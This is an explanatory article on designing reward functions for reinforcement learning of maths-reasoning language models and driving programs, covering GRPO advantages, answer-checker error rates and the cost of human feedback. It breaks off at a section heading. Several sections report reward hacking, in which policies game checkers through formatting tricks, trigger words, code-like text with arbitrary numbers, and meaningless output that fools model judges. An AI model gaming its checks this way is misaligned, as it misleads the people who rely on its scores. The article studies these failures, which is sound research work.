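# Choosing reward functions for AI in mathematics and driving, and the cost of human feedback

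## What a reward function is and how its values steer learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that produces the score is the reward function. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game players, driving programs and, more recently, language models that work through mathematics problems. In supervised learning, the trainer gives the system examples of correct behaviour to copy. A reward function provides no examples and only scores what the system does, so the score has to reflect everything the designer cares about.

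Someone therefore has to decide what earns points, who or what awards them, and how much each outcome is worth. Sutton and Barto give some simple examples in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. A robot escaping a maze loses a point for every time step it spends inside, so the fastest escape scores best. A chess program gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. They generally advise that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

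### Policies, attempts and returns

Suppose a language model has to multiply 47 by 36, and a driving program has to take a car 500 metres down a street to a junction. Each system under training is called a policy, meaning a rule that picks the next action from the current situation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the language model's situation as the problem plus everything written so far, and its action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The driving program's situation is the state of the road and the car, and its action is a command to the steering and pedals.

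One complete try, such as one written solution or one drive to the junction, is an attempt. Rewards can arrive at any step of it, and their sum is the return:

return = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the attempts the policy might produce. In the multiplication problem, every reward might be 0 except the last, which is 1 if the final number is 1,692 and 0 otherwise. For the drive, a designer might give 1 point for every 100 metres covered and subtract 2 for touching another object. Driving to the junction without touching anything then gives a return of 5.

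The points set an exchange rate between outcomes, and a designer can easily set one by accident. A drive that covers all 500 metres but scrapes a parked car returns 3, which is less than the 4 for a drive that stops cleanly after 400 metres. If the designer now gives 1 point for every 10 metres and leaves the collision penalty at 2, the totals become 48 and 40, so the drive with the scrape scores higher. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot that gains 1 point for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Under those values, a policy that collects four more cans but needs one more rescue is better, even if the person doing the rescuing would disagree.

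A reward function can add up separate terms. *CaRL* (2025), a method for training driving programs in simulation, instead starts with the share of the route completed and punishes infractions by either ending the attempt or multiplying that share by a number less than one. The multiplied penalty removes a fraction of the car's progress, so it does not depend on the units used to measure distance.

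### When the reward arrives

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores each step. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might calculate 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two. If it gets both products right but adds them incorrectly and gets 1,682 instead of 1,692, the outcome reward is 0, but a process reward gives credit for two of the three steps.

Outcome rewards are usually sparse, meaning that the policy receives one number at the end of an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Rewards given at many points, such as after each stretch of road, are dense. A sparse reward is hard to learn from when the policy almost never succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, describes a first run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task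 at all. A dense reward can instead teach the policy the wrong goal. In Sutton and Barto's example, a chess program that earns points for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

Reward shaping adds rewards or penalties to the designer's actual objective to guide learning. Some forms provably leave the best policy unchanged, but many do not. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training a language model on competition mathematics, uses shaping to discourage long solutions. Solutions of up to 16,384 tokens incur no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty grows linearly to one point at 20,480 tokens, so a correct solution of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 38 to 41 per cent.

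### Who or what does the scoring

For some tasks, no program can recognise a good result. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of explaining opportunity cost to a student, where a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two attempts at such a task and mark the better one, which produces a preference label. A second model, the reward model, trains on many of these labels until it can predict a score for attempts that no person has seen. The policy then trains with the predicted scores as its reward.

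Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. For example, a policy asked for the sum of all primes below 20 writes out its working and puts the final answer in a marked box, and a short program returns 1 if the box contains 77. For code, the verifier runs tests, and the designer can either require all of them to pass or give credit in proportion to how many pass. Lambert, who worked on the paper that coined the term, recalls that the name was originally going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" is broader, since a program can pass its tests without matching any single reference solution. Verifiers sometimes accept wrong attempts (false positives) or reject correct ones (false negatives). A rubric, which falls between a reward model and a fixed program, is a written list of criteria that a person or a language model uses to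 score an attempt.

Any of these scorers can go wrong through reward hacking, in which a policy gains high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In a common case that Verma describes, the designer adds a small reward for putting the answer in the right format, hoping to give a weak model a start, and the model learns perfect formatting while its accuracy stays at zero. The fix is to reward the format only when the answer is also correct. A less obvious case arose when Verma trained a model to answer questions by searching and rewarded it for overlap with the reference answer. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

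### From scores to updates

A score alone does not tell the training algorithm whether to make an attempt more or less likely. A 0.7 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second network. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the average score of that group serves as the expectation. Each attempt i then receives an advantage:

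Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a cap on how much a single update can change their probabilities.

Suppose the model tries 47 × 36 four times and only the first attempt is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If a correct answer scores 10 instead of 1, the mean becomes 2.5 and the standard deviation about 4.33, but the advantages are still about 1.73 and −0.58. *ViRA* (2026) proves that multiplying all the scores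 in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. *DAPO* therefore gets the same advantages by scoring answers 1 and −1 as others get with 1 and 0.

Values between the extremes do affect the advantages. Suppose the second attempt got both products right but made a mistake in the addition, and the designer decides to give it partial credit. The amount of credit affects the advantage of every attempt, including the second.

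| Credit for the half-right attempt | Advantage of the right attempt | Advantage of the half-right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | −0.24 | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.89 | −1.00 |

With a credit of 0.2, the half-right attempt still scores below the group's mean, so training makes it less likely, but by less than before. In this group, training makes the attempt more likely only if its credit exceeds one third. With a credit of 0.9, the model gets almost as much reward for a half-right attempt as for a correct one.

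The same partial credit has a different effect when no attempt in the group is right. Scores of 0.5, 0, 0, 0 give an advantage of 1.73 to the first attempt and −0.58 to each of the others. Scores of 0.01, 0, 0, 0 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a version of this for shaping rewards, in which the coefficient meant to keep the shaping term small cancels out when every attempt in the group fails. On the hardest problems, a bonus of 0.01 that a designer meant to have little influence is therefore in effect the whole reward.

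When a reward adds several components, their relative scale also matters. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that rescaling one component can change which behaviour GRPO favours, as the change from 100 metres to 10 did in the driving example. According to *CorrGRPO* (2026), the component on the largest scale also tends to dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Both papers propose variants of GRPO that depend less on these scales.

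Under an outcome reward, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so the two correct products in the solution that ended in 1,682 become less likely along with the faulty addition. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, which normalises the step scores across the whole group and gives each token, as its advantage, the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. A correct early step can still get a negative advantage if the later steps score badly enough.

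Some researchers drop the division by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) did so in Dr. GRPO, a variant meant to remove biases in the original. Without the division, the scores 1, 0, 0, 0 give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, and raising the 1 to 10 gives 7.5 and −2.5, so the size of the reward matters again. Dropping the division also changes how much weight each problem gets in training. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated this effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for one language model. For very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time would receive 24.7 per cent of the training signal with the division and 13.9 per cent without it. In their simulated run with groups of eight, the difference was much smaller, with 17.0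 per cent with the division and 14.3 per cent without it.

### When every attempt scores the same

If all four attempts at 47 × 36 are right, each gets a reward of 1, which is also the mean reward. The standard deviation is then zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by zero. The same happens if all four attempts are wrong. In both cases, no attempt scores better than another, so the policy does not change.

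Bay and Yearick give a formula for the strength of the update under right-or-wrong scoring. If k attempts out of G are correct, the strength is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is 0.5 when two of four are right, 0.43 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. A policy that solves a problem with probability p gets all G attempts right or all of them wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem it solves one time in twenty, this happens in about 66 per cent of groups of eight. Across Big-Math the figure is 44 per cent for groups of eight and 59 per cent for groups of four. Larger groups lower the figure only up to a point, because the model whose attempts were recorded solved 11.2 per cent of the problems either always or never in 64 tries.

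The same waste occurs in real training runs. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems with eight attempts per problem, about 70 per cent of the training steps produced no update, and the run seemed to be making so little progress that Verma nearly stopped it. *DAPO* discards groups whose attempts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups, which raised its AIME score from 42 to 50 per cent. Partial credit can also produce updates, because two wrong attempts can then receive different rewards, but it helps only if the attempt with more credit is closer to a correct answer.

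### Paying for each judgement or paying once

Reinforcement learning needs so many scores that their cost is a separate design question. *DAPO* draws 16 attempts at each of 512 problems in every round of sampling, or 8,192 attempts. At one minute per attempt, a person would need about 137 hours to score one round. *DeepSeekMath* trained on around 144,000 questions with 64 attempts each, or more than nine million attempts in a single pass through the questions.

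One way to obtain a reward signal is to pay people to judge every attempt, such as a passenger to rate each drive or a mathematician to grade each proof. The cost then rises with the number of attempts. GRPO raises it further because it needs several attempts at each task, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose attempts all receive the same reward. At Big-Math's rate for groups of eight, over two fifths of the paid-for groups would have been of this kind.

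The alternative is to pay once for a checker, a rubric or a reward model and then apply it to every attempt. Most of the human work then comes before training. For *DAPO*, that work went into collecting some 17,000 problems and getting their answers into whole-number form so that a simple rule could compare them. RLHF also takes this approach, although it begins with people judging attempts one by one. The developer buys a limited number of preference labels, and a reward model trained on them scores all later attempts.

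A reward model trained only once can fall behind as the policy changes, and *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining it on the policy's newer attempts, mixed with 10 per cent of the older data. A language model that applies a rubric needs computing time for every attempt. It is much cheaper than a human annotator, but Pan and colleagues point out that such judges tend to favour their own writing and that their judgements can depend on the order in which they see two answers. A human rater who misjudges one drive affects one attempt, whereas a checker that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer will accept it every time, and training will make that kind of answer more common.

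## Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem

A calculator can serve as the reward function for arithmetic. For 47 × 36, a program computes the product and gives a reward of 1 if the policy's final number matches it and 0 otherwise. Each check costs almost nothing, and nobody has to write an answer key because the program can compute the answer to any generated problem. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they could check answers exactly, they could deliberately add errors to the reward and measure the effects.

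The calculator checks only the final number, so a reward of 0 does not show where the policy made its mistake. A single reward of 1 is weak evidence of how the policy got the answer, since it could have multiplied, remembered the product or guessed. A high average reward over thousands of different multiplication problems is good evidence that the policy can multiply, because guesses would seldom be right.

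A calculator cannot solve word problems, so for most mathematics the trainer needs a stored reference answer and a program that compares the policy's answer with it.

### From a page of working to a 0 or a 1

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why comparing a model's answer with the reference answer is harder than it sounds. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, if each holds treasure with probability 1/5, independently of the others. The reference answer is 448/15625. The model writes out its working and ends with 0.028672, which is the same number in decimal form.

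The checker must first extract the answer, usually by taking the contents of the last marked box in the text. If there is no box, the attempt typically earns 0, however good the working is. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, by up to 10 percentage points.

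Next the checker normalises both answers by removing differences that don't affect their mathematical meaning. It strips spaces and stray punctuation, treats "1,692" and "1692" as the same number, and converts typesetting code for a fraction into the fraction itself.

The program then tests whether the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer. If the reference answer is 448/15625, a checker that compares strings of characters would reject 0.028672, while one that compares values would divide 448 by 15,625 and accept it. Algebra software can also determine that x(x + 1) equals x² + x. Finally, the program gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

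Each step involves choices that the designer may barely notice. An audit by Xin, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, tested four configurations of widely used checkers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8 per cent of them and the most lenient 95.2 per cent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the rewrites. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger, as it would with a tolerance of one part in ten thousand. Such a checker rejects 1,693 as the product of 47 and 36, which is 1,692, but accepts 169,201 as the product of 470 and 360, which is 169,200.

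Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, note that a rule-based checker may not match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90 degrees in a geometry problem. A programmer can add a rule for each case, but only if someone has thought of it.

### The rewards behind DeepSeek-R1

The best-known use of such a checker is in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to copy. Its training questions included about 26,000 mathematics problems, from school examinations to international olympiads, each with a number, expression or equation as its answer. The accuracy reward was 1 if the model's answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.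 A format reward encouraged the model to place its reasoning between two designated tags, so that people could tell the reasoning from the answer. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

GRPO limits the effect of giving formatting the same weight as accuracy. Suppose a correct answer and correct formatting each earn 1 point, and the model makes four attempts at a problem. One is right and well formatted (2 points), two are wrong but well formatted (1 point each), and one is wrong and badly formatted (0 points). The mean is 1, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under the accuracy reward alone, each wrong attempt would have received −0.58, so the formatting reward removes the penalty for the two that are well formatted. Once the model formats every attempt correctly, all four receive the same extra point, and only accuracy affects the advantages.

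This works only if some attempts are right. Verma's model, which learned perfect formatting and nothing else, had no correct answers to learn from. R1-Zero already solved 15.6 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems before training, and 77.9 per cent by the end. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. Fixed rules scored all of the roughly 5.3 million attempts, which covered mathematics, code, science and logic.

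DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model on these tasks because its researchers had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also take a great deal of computing and complicate the process. The company did use learned reward models for general requests such as creative writing, where rules could not score the responses. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training its second model, R1, because it had found that more steps with that signal could lead to reward hacking.

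R1 also received a reward unrelated to correctness. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of its words that were in the target language. This slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people found the result easier to read.

### How often checkers are wrong

Cai and colleagues counted the errors that checkers made in grading a seven-billion-parameter language model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 correct answers (10.4 per cent of the 500) and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge wrongly rejected 81 answers (16.2 per cent) and wrongly accepted 168 (33.6 per cent). One of the attempts it wrongly accepted contained no numerical answer.

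Larger tests also show that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues assembled 8,000 attempts at problems from four training collections and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each as right or wrong. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators on 1,000 examples. For each of three common rule-based checkers, more than 99 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. But the checkers recognised only 86 per cent of the correct answers on average, and 78 per cent on the hardest collection. The checkers did worse as the models producing the answers got better, because the problems that only a strong model can solve tend to have answers that are hard to compare. A checker that works well enough early in training may therefore reject more correct work later on.

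Models used as judges more often accept wrong answers than reject correct ones, but there are exceptions. Gupta and Joshi cite a learned reward model for mathematics that accepted 2.0 per cent of wrong responses and rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones.

Published error rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Xu and colleagues, whom Gupta and Joshi also cite, found that 38.5 per cent of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The 14 per cent implied by Huang's recall figure is instead a share of correct answers, and Cai's 10.4 per cent is a share of all the answers checked. To predict the effect on training, the designer needs separate error rates for correct and wrong answers.

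### What errors do to the learning signal

The false negative rate is the probability that the checker rejects an attempt, given that the attempt is correct. The false positive rate is the probability that it accepts an attempt, given that the attempt is wrong. If these are the only two things that determine an error, a correct attempt earns on average

1 − false negative rate

and a wrong one earns on average

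false positive rate.

Training can only tell the two apart by the gap between these averages:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index, or J. A perfect checker has a J of 1. When J is 0, correct and wrong attempts receive the same average reward, so the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is below 0, wrong attempts receive a higher average reward than correct ones.

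If a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong attempts and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, J is 0.7. In a group of four attempts with one correct, a perfect checker gives the correct attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. With the faulty checker, the correct attempt receives an average reward of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.1, so the group's mean is 0.275 on average. The average advantages are then 0.525 and −0.175, which are the original values multiplied by J, because subtracting the mean removes the false positive rate as a constant. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

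Applying this formula to the MATH-500 figures requires the number of correct answers among the 500. The table shows the result assuming 250 were correct. Putting the model judge's figures directly into the formula would give 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, which looks usable but is incorrect.

| | Rule-based checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers it rejected, out of 500 items | 52 | 81 |
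| Wrong answers it accepted, out of 500 items | 0 | 168 |
| False negative rate, if 250 answers were correct | 20.8% | 32.4% |
| False positive rate, if 250 answers were correct | 0% | 67.2% |
| J, if 250 answers were correct | 0.79 | 0.00 |

The choice of 250 hardly matters for the judge. If n answers were correct, its J is 1 − 168/(500 − n) − 81/n, which peaks at only 0.035, when n is about 205. Whatever the true split, the judge's verdicts on these items carried almost no information about which answers were right.

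Training results also favour rule-based rewards. Cai and colleagues trained four models with each kind of reward, and all four had higher average scores over six mathematics benchmarks with the rule-based checker than with the model judge. The average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 25.2 per cent to 41.1 with the rule-based reward but only to 29.6 with the judge. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B improved from 12.6 to 15.9 with rules and fell to 8.7 with the judge.

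### Random errors mostly slow learning

The formula assumes that the checker makes errors at random. As long as J is positive, the average update then still points in the right direction, and the policy should reach the same result more slowly. Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, which left J at only 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards.

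When Lv and colleagues ran the same experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the model collapsed with 30 per cent of the rewards reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower progress. Errors with the same J can also differ in their effect. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write code with J fixed at 0.3. It scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Real training runs also have limited budgets, so the slower progress that the theory predicts may mean a lower final score.

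If the designer knows the two error rates, changing the reward values can undo random errors on average. Cai and colleagues replace the reward r with

(r − false positive rate) / J

For the checker with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent, an accepted attempt then receives a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A correct attempt passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong attempt averages 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give, though individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks.

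This correction does nothing if the designer feeds the new values into GRPO in the usual way. The new values differ from 1 and 0 only by a constant and a multiplier, and neither changes GRPO's advantages, as *ViRA* proved. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. They also developed a variant that needs only the false negative rate. They estimated this rate during training by having a small language model recheck a tenth of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. With this variant, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.1 per cent instead of 41.1. In a run with a smaller model, the rechecking took only about 8,000 calls. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either correction against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

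### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers usually make systematic errors. For example, a checker that cannot match decimals with fractions rejects every correct decimal when the reference answer is a fraction. The frequency of this error depends on how often the policy writes decimals, which changes during training.

Egashira and colleagues built such errors into their exact arithmetic checker one at a time and trained two small models with DAPO. False negatives were fairly harmless. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common typesetting format, the models stopped using the format, then learned at nearly the normal pace and ended with a similar score. In a harsher version, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and Gupta and Joshi report that the policy learned to answer in Chinese. When a checker rejects correct answers, training favors other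 ways of being correct, which may not be ones the designer would have chosen.

False positives did more damage. In one run the checker also accepted wrong answers within a fixed relative distance of the true one. A designer might choose this deliberately, reasoning that 1,691 is a better answer to 47 × 36 than 12 is. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer fell inside the tolerance. Almost every attempt then earned a reward of 1, so the model had little left to learn from and kept giving approximately right answers.

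In other runs, the checker accepted any attempt that contained a particular word. With an exact checker, the model answered 85.6 per cent of the sums correctly. When the word was a polite opening, the model reached 64.3 per cent, because it could add the word and otherwise reason as before. When the word was associated with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, because the model learned to write something that looked like computer code and then state an arbitrary number instead of doing the arithmetic.

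J does not predict this failure, because it measures the checker's accuracy only on the current policy's attempts. Suppose the magic word appears in 1 per cent of wrong attempts at the start. The false positive rate is then 1 per cent and J is 0.99, close to perfect. Those few attempts earn full reward, so training makes the word more common. By the time it appears in every attempt, the false positive rate is 100 per cent and J is 0. A checker with a lower total error rate can even be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues found that an error pattern spread unevenly around the true answer made training collapse, while its symmetric counterpart, which has a higher error rate, only made training plateau.

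In these experiments, the damage was predicted by how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how much better it scored when it did. The policy did not exploit a false positive that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. This suggests testing a checker for patterns that always succeed, as well as counting its mistakes.

A designer might also use a cheap, faulty checker for most training steps and an expensive, accurate one for the rest. According to Gupta and Joshi, an accurate check on every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required an accurate check on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. The saving is modest in that case, because the accurate checker has to score half of the training run.

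### Rules or models as checkers

Huang and colleagues looked for the same problem in checkers that nobody had sabotaged. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with several checkers and compared the reward during training with GPT-4o's judgement of the same model's answers. Training with a purely rule-based checker brought the average score on six benchmarks to 55.0 per cent. A hybrid checker, which used rules first and consulted a small language model only about answers the rules had rejected, brought it to 57.3 per cent but took about a quarter more training time. The rules rejected almost all wrong answers in the easy cases, and the small model recovered correct answers that the rules had missed.

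They then tried to improve the small model by training it specifically to check answers. On a fixed set of rejected attempts, it recognised 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49, and its acceptances became more reliable. But it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply and GPT-4o's assessment began to diverge from it. Training eventually collapsed because the policy had learned to produce certain kinds of meaningless output that the checker accepted. Even the best version of the policy saved before the collapse scored only 55.6 per cent.

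When Huang and colleagues attacked the untrained judge directly with meaningless or misleading answers, it accepted many of them. They suspect that the policy didn't exploit this during training because it was too weak to find such answers. Larger judges were usually harder to fool. Judges that write out their reasoning before reaching a verdict were easy to mislead, but one that gave only a verdict held up better, staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout a training run.

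Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review also ended in collapse. Li and colleagues trained a policy against a model judge ten times from different random starting points, and in five runs the policy's output became mostly empty. Training the judge further on the outputs it had wrongly accepted prevented these collapses, but a new search still found outputs that the improved judge accepted between 9 and 31 per cent of the time.

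All this supports DeepSeek's decision to use fixed rules where it could. A rule-based checker rejects some correct answers, which slows training and perhaps lowers final accuracy by a few points, but a model judge with exploitable false positives can ruin the training run. Rules can have exploitable false positives too, as the off-by-one tolerance shows, but a programmer can usually find and fix them more easily.

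### When random rewards seem to work

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had no connection to its answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained with correct rewards. By the reasoning above, the unconnected rewards should have taught the model nothing, since J is 0 and every attempt has an average advantage of 0.

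Random rewards cannot have taught the model any mathematics, so the ability must have been there already. Researchers disagree about what brought it out. Shao and colleagues credit the cap on how much one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that the cap tends to reinforce what the model already does often, in this case reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues suspect that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Chen and colleagues calculate that the cap's effect is too small to explain the result. They attribute it to the strength of the model, since they also saw gains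 in models outside the Qwen family.

The gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. These results fit Wu's explanation well but do not rule out the others. The three groups also used different prompts and training settings.

Given this result, a new reward that raises a model's score by 15 points may have taught the model something, or almost any reward might have done the same. Experiments that compare reward functions therefore need a run with random rewards as a baseline, as a drug trial needs a placebo. They also need models from more than one family and test problems written after the models' training data was collected. Much existing work does not meet these requirements. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. The finding that a model can tolerate having 40 per cent of its rewards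 reversed also comes from a Qwen model, tested on MATH-500, and the Llama model in the same study did much worse.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a checker that never misjudges an answer can reward bad mathematics. Suppose the policy, working out 47 × 36, calculates 47 × 30 as 1,400 and 47 × 6 as 292. The first product is 10 too low and the second is 10 too high, so their sum, 1,692, is correct. The checker gives a reward of 1, and training makes both false products more likely. The reward is right if the designer wanted only a correct answer, but if the designer wanted sound reasoning, this attempt is a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi note. The published error rates of answer checkers leave such cases out.

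One reply is that mistakes rarely cancel out. A policy that computes 47 × 30 as 1,400 will fail on most other sums that use the product, and over a long run unsound methods should receive less reward than sound ones. This argument is persuasive for arithmetic with fresh numbers, but weaker when the answer is easy to guess. *DeepSeek-R1* also trained on 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, where a blind guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. The argument is also weaker on hard problems, because a larger share of the few correct answers may be luck, and GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. One success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 3.87, whether it came from sound reasoning or luck.

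Some unsound methods also pass the check every time. In another study from Gupta and Joshi's review, Helff and colleagues trained models on puzzles where the task is to find a general rule behind a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels. One model learned to list the labels case by case instead of finding a rule, and the checker accepted this on up to 74 per cent of the hard puzzles.

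DeepSeek did not score the reasoning because its researchers suspected that steps prescribed by people would keep the model from finding better ones. An answer checker rewards any method that reaches the correct answer. Process reward models, which score each step, give up some of that freedom to catch errors such as the two false products. Proofs don't allow a choice between scoring the answer and scoring the steps, because the argument is itself the result and there is no final number to compare. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

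## Giving partial credit for steps in mathematics

An answer checker rewards a solution to 47 × 36 in which the errors in two products cancel out, but not a solution whose only error is in the final addition. Scoring each step would distinguish the two, but it requires a way to judge the steps. Developers usually use a process reward model, a language model that reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability that the work is still correct. Training one requires thousands of solutions with labeled steps. Researchers first paid people to label the steps, then looked for ways to replace human labeling.

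### Comparing the two kinds of feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers and also measured trace error, which is how often a solution with the right answer contains a false step. For example, the model correctly found that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote along the way that a day contains two days.

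To obtain step labels, the researchers showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. All steps before the mistake were labeled correct, and the mistake and all steps after it were labeled incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

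One policy learned from final answers alone, by making 96 attempts at each problem and training on those that reached the right number. Another imitated the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K, which Uesato and colleagues count as process feedback. The two policies gave wrong answers about equally often (23.5 and 22.3 per cent of the time), but the trace error rate was 19.8 per cent for the first and 11.4 per cent for the second. Outcome feedback was more efficient for anyone who needs only the answer, since it took at most four tokens of human-supplied text per question instead of hundreds.

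The human step labels helped less than this result might suggest. Starting from the policy that imitated human solutions, the team trained one version using a reward model trained on the step labels and another using a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. The step labels led to 12.9 per cent wrong answers and a trace error of 3.8 per cent, compared with 12.7 and 3.4 per cent for the answer labels, which cost nothing. These differences are far too small to matter, given that annotators checked only 200 solutions per policy and often disagreed.

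The reward model trained on answers had apparently learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a false step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that mathematics may be a favourable case for outcome feedback, because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. They expect outcome feedback to do worse where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

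### Eight hundred thousand human labels

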